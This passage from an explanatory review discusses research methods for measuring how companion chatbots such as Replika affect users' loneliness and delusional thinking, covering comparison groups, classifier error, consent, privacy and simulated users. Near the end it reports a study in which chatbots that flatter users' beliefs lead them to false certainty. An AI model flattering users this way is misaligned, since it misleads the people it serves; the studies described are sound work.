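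The analysis subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among Replika users. For example, if the share of posts with language about loneliness rises from 2.0% to 2.8% among Replika users and from 2.0% to 2.2% in the comparison group, the estimate is 0.6 percentage points. The actual estimates for loneliness ranged from 0.44 to 0.58 points, depending on the comparison group. For language about suicidal thoughts, they ranged from 0.61 to 1.39 points.

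As in panel studies, an event such as a break-up could still explain both the lonelier language and the interest in Replika. Some people may also have used the app long before their first forum post, which is the dividing date.

Even if the change in language was real, people may not have become lonelier. Yuan and colleagues analysed people's entire Reddit timelines, and someone who joins a forum about companion chatbots has a new reason to write about being lonely. The program that identified lonely posts was right about 90% of the time in tests. If its false-positive rate rose from 10.0% to 10.6% because people were writing about new subjects, that alone could produce an effect of the reported size.

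The estimates are group averages, although the data contain a separate history for each user. Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of companion chatbots. One used a chatbot to rehearse a difficult conversation with a friend. Another saw little need for friends any more and said, "I feel like Replika is enough for me." The interviews make it plausible that companion chatbots help some people socially and isolate others, but the interviews rely on each person's own view of the cause.

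### Missing conversations and consent

A record from one company may cover only part of a person's AI use. Moore and colleagues note that chat logs often leave out some of the history, and Kihara carried material between ChatGPT and an AI on another platform. Suppose Lena moves all her essay requests from one assistant to another. The first company would see her reliance fall and the second would see it rise, although her habits had not changed, and only Lena could combine the two records.

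Users might reasonably hesitate to give anyone their chat logs, which can contain medical details, confessions, and information about friends and relatives who never agreed to take part in research. Someone who consents at the start of a long study cannot know what they will write six months later. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend dynamic consent, in which people can revisit their decision as the study goes on.

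Protecting privacy makes the evidence harder to check. No person read the conversations in the study by Phang and colleagues, and the researchers kept only the categories that the language model assigned, so nobody can go back to see why one user's trend line rose. Mehta and colleagues plan to release their labels without the text or times of the messages. Other researchers could then repeat the turn-by-turn analysis, but they couldn't tell ten delusional messages in one night from ten spread over ten weeks.

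Mehta and colleagues also warn that companies could use similar methods to find vulnerable users and exploit them. They consider their own classifier too inaccurate for diagnosis, population screening or automatic account restrictions.

### Simulated users

Researchers can avoid some of these risks by replacing the person with a model. With simulated users, they can run the same conversation with two versions of a chatbot, which they cannot do with a real person, and test harmful behaviour without harming anyone. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, for example, simulates perfectly rational users and finds that a chatbot that flatters their beliefs can still lead them to false certainty. It then tests one remedy that changes the chatbot and one that changes the user. But the results depend on the researchers' assumptions about how people change their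 minds. Mitchell and colleagues caution that simulated conversations become less realistic over long periods, can reproduce stereotypes, and may miss risks that are absent from the training data. *DelusionEval* (2026) stays closer to real events by giving chatbots 677 conversation histories from the logs of 18 users and examining the chatbots' responses. But the logs cannot show how a conversation would have continued after a different answer, because the user might have reacted differently. To check a simulator, researchers could give it the first half of a real user's history and compare its continuation with what that person went on to write. They would need to do this for each user, because a simulator could predict the right number of delusional users and still be wrong about who they are.
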